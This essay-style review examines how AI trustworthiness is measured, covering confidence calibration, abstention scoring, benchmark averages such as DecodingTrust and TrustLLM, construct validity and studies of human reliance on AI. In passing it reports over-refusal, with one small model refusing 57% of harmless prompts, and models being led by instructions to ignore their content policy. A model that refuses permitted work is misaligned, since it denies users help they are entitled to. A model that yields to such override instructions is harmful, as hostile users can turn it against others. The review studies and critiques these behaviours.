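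This research does sometimes use the broad word "trustworthy". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Before training, these models state a narrow range of confidences, mostly too high. This leaves them too few different confidences to try out during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The remedy is an earlier round of training that teaches the model to use the whole scale, with targets based on its own repeated attempts. This improved calibration on 16 benchmarks and helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. The conclusion presents the work as "a foundation for reliable and trustworthy reasoning models", although the experiments used academic test questions and involved no people. The claim about reliability is fair, but calling the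 models trustworthy on this evidence is an example of the fourth step of narrowing.

### Paying models to say "I don't know"

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, but ordinary grading discourages this. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) proposes that benchmarks record each response as correct, incorrect or abstained, and sometimes give credit for abstaining.

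The penalty for a mistake should depend on the use. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) accounts for this by grading answers with an adjustable threshold. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15, a mistake loses 0.85, and abstaining earns zero. A model with a 90% chance of being right gains 0.05 on average by answering, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.15. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above the threshold. But as the paper warns, the rule only provides an incentive. A model that can't estimate its chance of being right can't follow the rule, even if it understands it.

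Users can put the same rule into a prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses several wordings, including a table of points in which "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a plain instruction to answer only when more than 75% sure. These set the same threshold. A model that declines more often after reading such a prompt has not necessarily followed it, since it may be declining the wrong questions.

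### How often leading models guess

The most widely reported figures on guessing come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. It is run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part.

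In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) compared models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added two more OpenAI models. The effort setting controls how much computation a model may use to answer.

| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
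| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | maximum | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 4% |

The differences are large but easy to misread. The calculation leaves out the questions GPT-6.2 Astra got right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. A false date that a model has learned and gives with high confidence also counts the same as one it makes up on the spot, so the rate does not show that the model was guessing in the everyday sense.

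The rate is also easy to lower in the wrong way, since a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. In early December, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%.

For this reason, Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of questions answered correctly and a net score, which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. In early December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. It must therefore have answered about 12% incorrectly, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. In October, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly and about 5% incorrectly, and it declined or only partly answered the other 37%.

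Which of the two models deserves more trust depends on who is asking and why. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and by that measure Fable 5.2 is ahead. Under the stricter rule with the 85% threshold, the same results would give Fable 5.2 about 1.7 points per 100 questions and Carbon about 4.5, which would put Carbon ahead. (Fable 5.2 might decline more questions if it were told about the stricter rule.) A journalist who checks every fact before printing it may prefer the model that gives more correct answers. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together, and has no way to check the answer, may be better off with the model that declines more often.

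### Deciding when to ask a person

Confidence scores are most useful for deciding which answers a person should look at. Jiang and colleagues suggest using their score to send doubtful decisions to a human operator, and Xiong and colleagues intend theirs for the same use. The requirements for such a score depend on how decisions are handed over to the operator.

A clinic that has time to check 50 scans a day needs only a good ranking, so that it can send the 50 most doubtful scans to a doctor. The 2018 trust score may be enough for this, on data where it works. If the clinic instead wants to check every scan that is risky enough to justify the doctor's time, it needs confidence scores that match how often the program is right. Suppose that missing one mistake is as bad as using the doctor's time for 20 checks, and that the doctor always catches the mistake. The clinic should then check every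 scan with more than a 5% chance of being wrong, or less than 95% confidence. If the program gives 97% confidence to scans that it gets right only 85% of the time, the doctor will check none of them, however good the ranking is.

Jiang and colleagues also mention using the scores to monitor a program after it goes into service. If the scores fall after a hospital buys a new scanner, the new images probably differ from the ones the program learned from, and the hospital has reason to test the program again.

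NetTrustScore can't help with any of these decisions because it needs the correct answer to every question, which nobody has for a new patient. It can only compare networks on a test beforehand, and the Brier score can do that too, is just as simple to calculate, and doesn't favour the network that is always certain.

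## Trustworthiness as an average of benchmark scores

Confidence scores only help people judge whether a program's answers are right. Benchmark suites, collections of tests for language models, cover many more of the qualities that governments list under trustworthy AI, such as fairness and privacy. But researchers often average the results, and the average can stay nearly as high even if most of those qualities get much worse. Some tests also measure something other than the quality they are named after.

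### What DecodingTrust asks a model to do

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time, on eight dimensions of trustworthiness. They also scored six small open models. Each dimension includes several tests, and the table describes one from each. It also gives three models' overall scores out of 100, rounded.

| Dimension | What one test asks the model to do | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
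|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Continue a text without producing abuse | 80 | 47 | 41 |
| Stereotype bias | Agree or disagree with stereotypes about groups of people | 98 | 87 | 77 |
| Adversarial robustness | Classify sentences that someone has altered to cause mistakes | 51 | 57 | 64 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Cope with unfamiliar input, such as Shakespearean English | 76 | 74 | 88 |
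| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | Do a task after seeing misleading examples | 56 | 81 | 78 |
| Privacy | Supply email addresses from its training data (it should fail) | 97 | 70 | 66 |
| Machine ethics | Recognise that an action is immoral | 41 | 86 | 77 |
| Fairness | Predict who earns over $50,000 a year, from details that include race and sex | 100 | 78 | 64 |
| Average of the eight | | 74.7 | 72.5 | 69.2 |

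Wang and colleagues did not include an average like the one in the bottom row, but a public leaderboard based on their work sorts models by average score, according to *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025).

By that average, Llama-2, a small model from Meta, is the most trustworthy of the three. Its lead depends on the fairness score, which is based on the difference between groups in how often a model predicts a high income. If a model predicts a high income for 60% of the men and 40% of the women, the gap is 0.2 and the score is 80. A model that predicted a low income for everybody would have no gap and score 100. Llama-2 and three other small models scored exactly 100. The scores don't show whether these models gave everyone the same prediction, but Wang and colleagues warn that a higher fairness score also indicates "a lower prediction capacity".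 Without fairness, Llama-2 falls to second, with an average of 71.1, compared with 71.7 for GPT-3.5 and 70.0 for GPT-4.

A model can also gain points by declining to answer. One part of out-of-distribution robustness, on which Llama-2 scored 99.8%, uses questions about events too recent for the model's training data. "I don't know" is usually the right reply to these questions, but the formula gives every refusal full credit. A model that refused every question would therefore get a perfect score, as it would on the hallucination rate.

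Even a single dimension's score can combine very different situations. GPT-4's 77 for stereotype bias is an average of three results. It scored 99 under ordinary instructions, which means it agreed with about 1% of the stereotypes, 93 when told to ignore its content policy, and 40 when told to be biased against particular groups. The average is too low for someone who uses GPT-4 to plan lessons, who will probably only ever see its behaviour under ordinary instructions, and too high for a company that opens it to anonymous users and has to plan for hostile ones who tell it to be biased.

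### TrustLLM tests six of its eight dimensions

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TrustLLM*, reviewed 600 papers and arrived at a different set of eight dimensions. They built tests for six of them and tried the tests on 16 models:

- truthfulness, for instance whether a model points out a false claim in a user's question
- safety, which includes refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones
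- fairness, for instance whether a model rejects stereotypes
- robustness, for instance whether small disturbances in the wording change its answers
- privacy, for instance whether it reveals personal information
- machine ethics, for instance whether it can tell right actions from wrong ones

The other two are transparency and accountability, which Sun and colleagues discuss but did not test because of "the difficulty of benchmarking" them. These qualities depend largely on what the developer does, such as whether it publishes how it trained the model and who answers for any harm, and a model's replies to test questions are little help in judging either. But both qualities are on the American and European lists of what makes AI trustworthy. Sun and colleagues found that ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, did well on their tests although the techniques behind its results remain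 undisclosed. A model can therefore have a high average over the six tested dimensions with very little transparency. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), a later benchmark study, uses the same six dimensions.

Sun and colleagues presented their main results as 31 separate rankings, one for each task, with no overall score. This makes conflicts between qualities visible. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, which did well at declining DecodingTrust's questions about recent events, refused 57% of harmless prompts in TrustLLM. Sun and colleagues call such models "overly aligned" and argue that this can compromise a model's overall trustworthiness.

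### A pruned model with a better fairness score

Other researchers have since combined TrustLLM's scores into a single number. In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how to make trustworthy language models small enough for phones and similar devices. One way to shrink a larger model is pruning, which sets some of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to zero. Another is quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely.

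Lin and colleagues used four of TrustLLM's six tested dimensions, leaving out truthfulness and safety. They averaged the tests within each dimension, then averaged the four dimensions and used the result as "the indicator of model trustworthiness". The table shows the effect of setting two of every four neighbouring parameters to zero in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. SparseGPT and Wanda are methods of choosing which parameters to set to zero.

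| Version | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.29 | 49.16 | 71.62 | 36.03 | 59.52 |
| Pruned with SparseGPT | 66.02 | 47.75 | 56.76 | 44.65 | 53.79 |
| Pruned with Wanda | 59.61 | 42.22 | 47.27 | 72.04 | 55.29 |

Pruning with Wanda lowered the model's scores by about 22 points on ethics, 7 on privacy and 24 on robustness. But its fairness score doubled, from 36.03 to 72.04, so its overall score fell by only about 4 points. The Wanda version therefore scores higher overall than the SparseGPT version, which is better on ethics, privacy and robustness. The SparseGPT version averages 56.8 on those three dimensions, and the Wanda version averages 49.7.

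Deleting half of a model's parameters is unlikely to have made it treat people more fairly. Lin and colleagues don't explain the jump, but it may come from how the tests are scored. One test checks whether a model shows a bias when users ask for its preferences, and Sun and colleagues count neutrality or a refusal to answer as good performance on their version of this test. A model too damaged to give a clear preference might look neutral. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out a similar weakness in DecodingTrust's fairness score, which doesn't depend entirely on correct predictions. In its experiments, a smaller Llama-2 model scored better on fairness than a larger one.

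Fairness also determines several of the other comparisons by Lin and colleagues. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-1.5B model scores 64.90 overall, while the larger Qwen2.5-7B scores 55.17. The two are within 7 points of each other on ethics, privacy and robustness, but the small model scores 71.82 on fairness and the large one 28.33. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate the 7-billion-parameter one, which they describe as a more reliable model to learn from, even though the 1.5-billion-parameter model scores almost 10 points higher on their own indicator.

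The average also hides an exception to Lin and colleagues' conclusion that quantized models beat small models trained from scratch on every dimension. SmolLM2-360M, one of the models trained from scratch, scores 48.59 on privacy, while the best quantized model in that comparison scores 41.08.

Their main practical advice, to quantize models rather than prune them, doesn't depend on the average. The original Qwen2.5-7B scores about 67 on robustness, the two quantized versions about 68, and the six pruned versions between 53 and 61. A reader can see this without deciding how much robustness matters compared with fairness.

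### What equal weights assume

A plain average gives each of the four dimensions a weight of 25%, so a point gained on fairness makes up for a point lost on ethics. Researchers who use the average may not have considered whether they accept this exchange, and the result can depend on the weights. If fairness had a weight of 20% and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, the SparseGPT version would score 54.4 and the Wanda version 54.2, which reverses their order. The Wanda version scores higher than the SparseGPT version only if fairness has a weight of more than about 21%. With a weight of more than about a third, it would also score higher than the original model.

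Equal weights don't give the dimensions equal influence. Across the original Llama-3.1-8B and the six pruned versions that Lin and colleagues tested, fairness scores span 40 points, while privacy scores span only 11. Fairness therefore affects the ranking much more, though nobody decided that it should. A 10-point difference may also mean something quite different on two tests with different questions and scoring.

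The weights also depend on how researchers divide trustworthiness into dimensions. Three of DecodingTrust's eight dimensions are kinds of robustness, so a plain average gives robustness a weight of 37.5%. If the three counted as one dimension, Llama-2's lead over GPT-4 would grow from about 5 points to nearly 13.

The formula stated in a paper can differ from the one used to calculate its results. DecodingTrust states weights of 40%, 30% and 30% for the three parts of its privacy score. GPT-4's scores on those parts are 77.27, 72.89 and 48.18, which would give a weighted score of 67.2. The published score is 66.11, the plain average of the three. The other models' scores also match a plain average. The difference between the two methods is about 1 point for GPT-4 and about 4 points for Alpaca-7B.

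A single average of benchmark scores can't suit both a hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes and a firm that screens job applications. The hospital has good reason to give privacy a large weight, while the firm has good reason to care more about fairness.

### Letting users choose the weights

Steinle, of the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, argues that users should choose the weights, and gives three examples using DecodingTrust's scores. With 60% of the weight on the three kinds of robustness, GPT-4 comes first with 71.9, while GPT-3.5 gets 71.8 and Llama-2 gets 69.7. With 30% on toxicity and 10% on each other category, Llama-2 comes first with 75.8, and GPT-4 gets 63.6. Llama-2 also comes first when all the weights are equal.

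Few people could say whether privacy should count for 20% or 25%, so Steinle proposes preference sampling, which doesn't require exact weights. The method draws thousands of random sets of weights and finds the model with the highest weighted total for each set. A model's trustworthiness score is the share of sets for which it ranks first. Users who care most about privacy can make large privacy weights more likely and specify how confident they are in that preference.

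This makes the value judgement explicit, but the resulting score is easy to misread. When Steinle applied the method to TrustLLM's results for 21 models without favouring any dimension, GPT-4 won about 45% of the draws and only five models ever won. ERNIE, which comes second when Steinle averages the same results, scored zero. A model that does well on every dimension without leading on any can look completely untrustworthy, and Steinle acknowledges that the method may penalise frequent runners-up. The score also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Adding a similar model can take wins away from an existing one, and Steinle suspects that GPT-3.5 took some from GPT-4 in this way.

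Better weights also can't correct a misleading score. With any positive weight on fairness, the jump in the Wanda version of Llama-3.1-8B's fairness score raises its overall score, whatever caused it. Steinle accepts a version of this point, writing that the method is only as good as the set of characteristics it combines.

### Keeping the dimensions apart

Someone who doesn't want to choose weights can reject any model that another model beats on every dimension. This rarely eliminates many models. Steinle found that it removed only one of the eight in DecodingTrust.

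*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting a profile instead of a total. The profile rates a system from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent) on each of eight dimensions, with a margin of uncertainty. If a decision needs a total, the evaluators must declare the weights before scoring and justify them for the intended use. The framework has no default weights. It also includes vetoes, so that good results elsewhere can't hide a serious failure. For example, an AI agent that takes unsafe actions at least 20% of the time gets 0 for safety, however well it does on the other safety tests.

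The profile can include some of what TrustLLM left untested, because the governance rating draws on documents and controls as well as on the system's behaviour. Where no suitable test exists, evaluators write "not applicable" instead of giving a zero or leaving the dimension out. But choosing a model remains difficult. Someone comparing ten models would have up to eighty ratings to consider, and the cut-off points between ratings are value judgements too. Raza and colleagues have yet to validate the framework in real deployments.

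### Construct validity

Using weights or profiles means assuming that a privacy score measures privacy and a fairness score measures fairness. Construct validity, a concept from psychology, is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is said to capture. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains why it matters for AI. Users care whether a model can do mathematics, rather than how it does on a particular benchmark, because they may want it to file their taxes or teach their children.

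One way to assess construct validity is to compare a test with other tests. If the clinic's depression questionnaire works, patients who score high on it should also tend to score high on other good measures of depression, such as a psychiatrist's interview. This is called convergent validity. The questionnaire's scores should be less closely related to measures of other things, such as back pain, which is called discriminant validity. If the scores correlated more strongly with back pain than with the interview, the clinic would have reason to suspect the questionnaire was mostly measuring poor sleep.

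Many benchmark developers offer no evidence that their benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks for alignment, which is about whether models behave as people intend, often had this problem because they measured qualities such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, and some of that evidence was merely a suggestion that the benchmark's design was closer to what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers often can't tell whether a difference of a point or two is due to chance.

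Bean and colleagues also found that 61.2% of the benchmarks measured something defined as a combination of several parts. They recommend measuring each part separately, though they accept that combining several measures can help when no single one is adequate. Their sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, so the percentages may not apply to those.

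### Comparing 56 benchmarks

*Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability, such as knowledge and reasoning, across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores were closely related to both general capability and the amount of computation used in training, so those benchmarks might be measuring something other than safety. A developer could train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety. "Safetywashing" is the paper's term for this practice.

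Sun and colleagues had similarly noticed that their trustworthiness rankings often resembled ordinary performance leaderboards, even though they had deliberately separated trustworthiness from usefulness. This isn't necessarily a fault in the tests, because a model that understands language better may really be better at recognising a stereotype, and competence is part of most accounts of trustworthiness. Greater capability can also make a model less trustworthy. Wang and colleagues found GPT-4 easier than GPT-3.5 to manipulate with malicious instructions, possibly because it follows instructions more precisely.

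Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and gave each benchmark a label such as "reasoning", "bias" or "refusal". They excluded four benchmarks on which the models' scores barely differed and four with formatting problems. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how closely the two benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

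Scores on benchmarks for the same capability tended to correlate, but scores on benchmarks with the same safety label often didn't. For bias, refusal and safety detection (recognising unsafe content), the correlations varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore choose a bias benchmark on which its model ranks well, even if the model ranks badly on another.

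Desai and colleagues checked this result using the models' answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared how well one shared ability estimate and two separate estimates predicted answers they had held back. Separate estimates improved the predictions by an average of 0.012 for pairs with the same capability label and 0.032 for pairs with the same safety label, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These differences are small but consistent with the rankings.

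A benchmark's format often mattered more than its subject for how models ranked. Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free responses matched against a fixed answer, and free responses graded by another language model. A shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject label (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Rankings for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark were also more alike than rankings for gender bias on different benchmarks. Averaging several benchmarks with the same format could therefore give a lot of weight to how well models handle that format.

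### When a bias benchmark measures reasoning

The BBQ benchmark is supposed to measure social bias. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model with a stereotype about men might answer "John", but so might a model that is bad at reasoning, and BBQ's accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

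Desai and colleagues found that rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A new model that reasons better could therefore score higher on BBQ accuracy without being less biased, and this is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

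DecodingTrust's fairness test has a related problem, because models that knew more tended to score worse on it. Its rankings were negatively related to knowledge benchmarks, and this relationship was stronger by 0.14 than the one with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model that knows about real income inequality may predict larger gaps between groups and lose points for it. This would help to explain why GPT-4 scored 64 while four small models scored 100. A bank that used GPT-4's predictions to decide on loans could still treat people from poorer groups unfairly, but the score can't separate that harm from general knowledge.

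Some safety benchmarks did measure something distinct. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it turns down harmless ones. Models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second, as its designers expected. Averaging the two scores hides this trade-off. A model that refuses everything would score 100 on refusal and 0 on over-refusal, and a model that refuses nothing would score 0 and 100, so both would average 50 even though the first would be useless and the second dangerous.

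### Averages of unrelated qualities

Weak correlations don't prove that safety benchmarks are badly made. Desai and colleagues point out that many safety concepts may have several parts, and that what counts as safe can depend on the user and the task. They also chose the labels themselves, because benchmark developers often describe only vaguely what they measure. Two "bias" benchmarks could disagree because each correctly measures a different kind of bias. The findings seem to last across generations of models, since they held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

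A total can also be useful when its parts are unrelated. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors and midwives use to assess newborns. It adds up ratings of heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, which need not rise and fall together. But the Apgar score describes one baby's condition at one moment, for staff who can see all five ratings, and researchers can compare the totals with what later happens to the babies. Lin and colleagues' average is not meant for a particular user or task, and they did not compare it with how the models behave in use. Someone putting the Wanda version of Llama-3.1-8B on a phone would learn more from its robustness score of 47.27 than from its trustworthiness score of 55.29.

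## Trust as a user's agreement with the system

A benchmark average involves no users, so it can't measure whether anyone trusts a model. Researchers who study explanations of AI do recruit people, and they often measure trust by what participants report or do, such as rating a program highly or agreeing with its answer. Ratings and agreement can both rise because a program has become more convincing, even if it hasn't become more reliable.

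### How LIME explains one prediction

Much of this research builds on LIME, the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Suppose a classifier reads messages from online discussion groups and decides whether each is about Christianity or atheism. To explain why it labelled one message "atheism", LIME makes thousands of copies of the message, deletes random words from each, and records the probability of atheism that the classifier gives to every copy. It then looks for a simple sum of word weights that imitates the classifier on these copies. The best weights are the ones that minimise the total, over all the copies, of

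closeness to the original × (classifier's probability − weighted sum)²

If copies of the message containing "Posting" tend to get a much higher probability of atheism than copies without it, LIME gives "Posting" a large weight. LIME also limits how many words may have a weight, so that a person can read the result. The weights describe the classifier's behaviour only around this message, and the weights for another message may be quite different.

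In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, the classifier labeled 94% of its test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it was using words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a pattern that was an accident of how the messages were collected, so it would probably fail on messages from other sources.

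### From accepting a prediction to choosing a model

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between a user trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Both definitions use the word "trust" itself, which may be why Benk and colleagues write that the paper never defines the term.

In their experiment on trusting single predictions, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users with a program instead of recruiting people. They marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy and called a prediction trustworthy if it stayed the same without them, so "trustworthy" here means that a prediction doesn't depend on certain words. The program then decided from each explanation whether to trust the prediction.

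The studies with people tested how they judged whole models. In one, participants saw explanations from the classifier that relied on "Posting" and from a version trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words, then picked the one they thought would do better in the real world. The first scored 94.0% on the original test messages but only 57.3% on a new set of web pages about religion, while the second scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Participants were good at picking the better classifier, whereas anyone going by the original test scores would have picked the worse one. In another study, people with no training in machine learning improved the worse classifier by deleting words that looked irrelevant in its explanations.

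In the best-known study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, and asked whether they trusted it to work well in the real world. Ten students said they did at first, but only three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

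Ribeiro and colleagues rightly counted this fall in trust as a success. But the students judged only a bad classifier, so the study can't show whether explanations would have lowered their trust in a good one too. The choice between two religion classifiers is better evidence, because participants had to tell the better model from the worse one to succeed.

### Asking people how much they trust a system

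In the most popular trust questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, people rate 12 statements about a system. One is about whether the system is deceptive, and others are about its reliability and integrity. The questionnaire covers more of what people ordinarily mean by trust than an error rate does, since a system can be accurate and still seem deceptive.

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) distinguishes perceived trust, which questionnaires record, from demonstrated trust, which people show by relying on a machine when they could have done otherwise. Miller notes that in experiments people's ratings don't always match their actions. Both are worth measuring, because people sometimes rely on a program they don't trust, like the clerk with the invoice-checking program.

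### Three reasons to agree

Researchers often measure trust through behaviour, by counting how often a participant's final answer matches the system's. Suppose three people use a program that labels beer reviews as positive or negative, and all three accept its answer, "positive". Anna had already read the review and decided it was positive. Ben wants to finish before lunch and clicks whatever the program suggests. Chloe found the review confusing and thinks the program is more likely to be right than she is. The measure counts all three the same way, although only Chloe accepts the answer because she trusts the program.

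Agreement can be high even if nobody pays attention to the system. In an experiment with beer reviews by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, people working alone were right about 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, a person who never looked at the AI's answers would still agree with it in

0.82 × 0.84 + 0.18 × 0.16 ≈ 0.72

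or about 72% of cases. An agreement rate of 80% in such a study would therefore show much less influence than it seems to.

Bansal and colleagues also asked participants how they had used the AI, and analysed 409 of the replies. A quarter of these participants made up their own minds first and used the AI to check, 22% mostly ignored it, and 13% mentioned following it when they couldn't decide. Agreement rates alone wouldn't show these differences.

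Researchers can exclude people like Anna by asking participants for their own answer first, then showing them the system's answer and counting how often they switch to it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, did this with 27 people and visual puzzles. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the AI's answer. Then showing them an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but raised their confidence in their own answers.

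Switching depends on how people rate themselves as well as how they rate the system. In the same study, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale went with about 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the AI. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take almost any advice, while an expert may think highly of the system and still keep their own answer. Ben might also switch to save time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* suggests that people may also go along with a system to avoid responsibility for the decision.

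Both measures are harder to apply to chatbots. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. For example, a user who asks for a letter, keeps two paragraphs and rewrites the third hasn't clearly agreed or disagreed with the system.

### Trust as accepting a risk

Better definitions help only if researchers apply them in their experiments. According to Benk and colleagues, an earlier review of 83 papers, by Vereschak and colleagues, found that researchers took definitions of trust from the social sciences but didn't properly build them into their experiments.

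In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) proposed a definition of trust that researchers can use to design experiments. A person trusts an AI model if they believe it will keep to a particular contract and they accept being vulnerable to what it does. The contract, which need not be legal, is the X in "A trusts B to do X", such as give correct answers, protect privacy or not discriminate by race.

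Vulnerability means that the person knows the model's failure could harm them. On this account, asking people whether they trust a model that does a trivial task for them measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because they have nothing to lose. Jacovi and colleagues judged that only two or three of seven text datasets that researchers use to study explanations involved enough effort and risk for questions about trust to make sense.

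Trust is warranted, in their terms, when the model's trustworthiness causes it. If a doctor trusts an accurate medical program because of its accuracy, the trust is warranted. If the doctor trusts it because of its beautiful interface, the trust is unwarranted, because the doctor would trust an inaccurate program with the same interface just as much.

Miller, who is one of Jacovi's co-authors, summarises the possibilities in a table:

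| | The system is trustworthy | The system is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **The person trusts it** | Warranted trust | Unwarranted trust |
| **The person distrusts it** | Unwarranted distrust | Warranted distrust |

The table simplifies the definition, since the doctor who is impressed by the interface belongs in the top left cell but has unwarranted trust. To find out whether a person's trust is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring it, changing how good the model is, and measuring it again. If researchers secretly made the medical program less accurate and the doctor's trust stayed the same, the doctor was not responding to its accuracy. The test is fair only if the doctor can notice the change, for example by seeing how patients turn out.

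### Should explanations raise trust?

According to Miller, most studies of explanations ask participants to rate their trust in a model and count an increase as a success. But researchers usually don't know whether participants ought to trust the model. If the model is poor, a good explanation should lower their trust, as it did with the wolves and huskies. Higher trust with one kind of explanation than with another therefore means little on its own, and researchers should also check whether people have stopped trusting systems that don't deserve it.

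Miller recommends giving participants experience of two systems, one of which the researchers have made worse, for example by adding random errors. Participants then choose which system will do the next task, before they see its answer. A good explanation should help them choose the better system more often. Participants also need something to lose, usually a bonus for good results. Miller accepts that losing a small bonus is nothing like undergoing the wrong operation, so such a study can't show that people would rely on the system when much more was at stake.

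Varying a system's trustworthiness is much harder outside a laboratory, because no hospital would let researchers make its diagnostic program worse. Miller responds that studies which don't vary trustworthiness aren't truly measuring the effect of explanations on trust. This may be too strict. A hospital that later learns the correct diagnoses could at least check whether its doctors followed the program more often when it was right, though this wouldn't show why they did.

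### When explanations make wrong advice convincing

Bansal and colleagues, including Ribeiro, tested whether explanations help people recognise an AI's mistakes. Some of the explanations came from LIME. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They chose the questions so that the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, which gave each a chance to correct the other's mistakes.

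On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's advice and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer didn't improve on this (88%). On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, this kind of explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they followed its advice more in both cases. But on book reviews, the explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews and learned to rely on it less.

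A study that measured only agreement could have reported the beer review and LSAT results as a success for explanations. Participants' opinions would also have been misleading. On beer reviews, 70% found the AI useful when it came with explanations written by an expert, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, but the explanations didn't significantly improve their decisions.

### Explanations from language models

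Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from a made-up AI system called Theta. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones. An answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last two columns of the table are averages over right and wrong answers.

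| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Overall agreement | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 72.7% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 51.5% |

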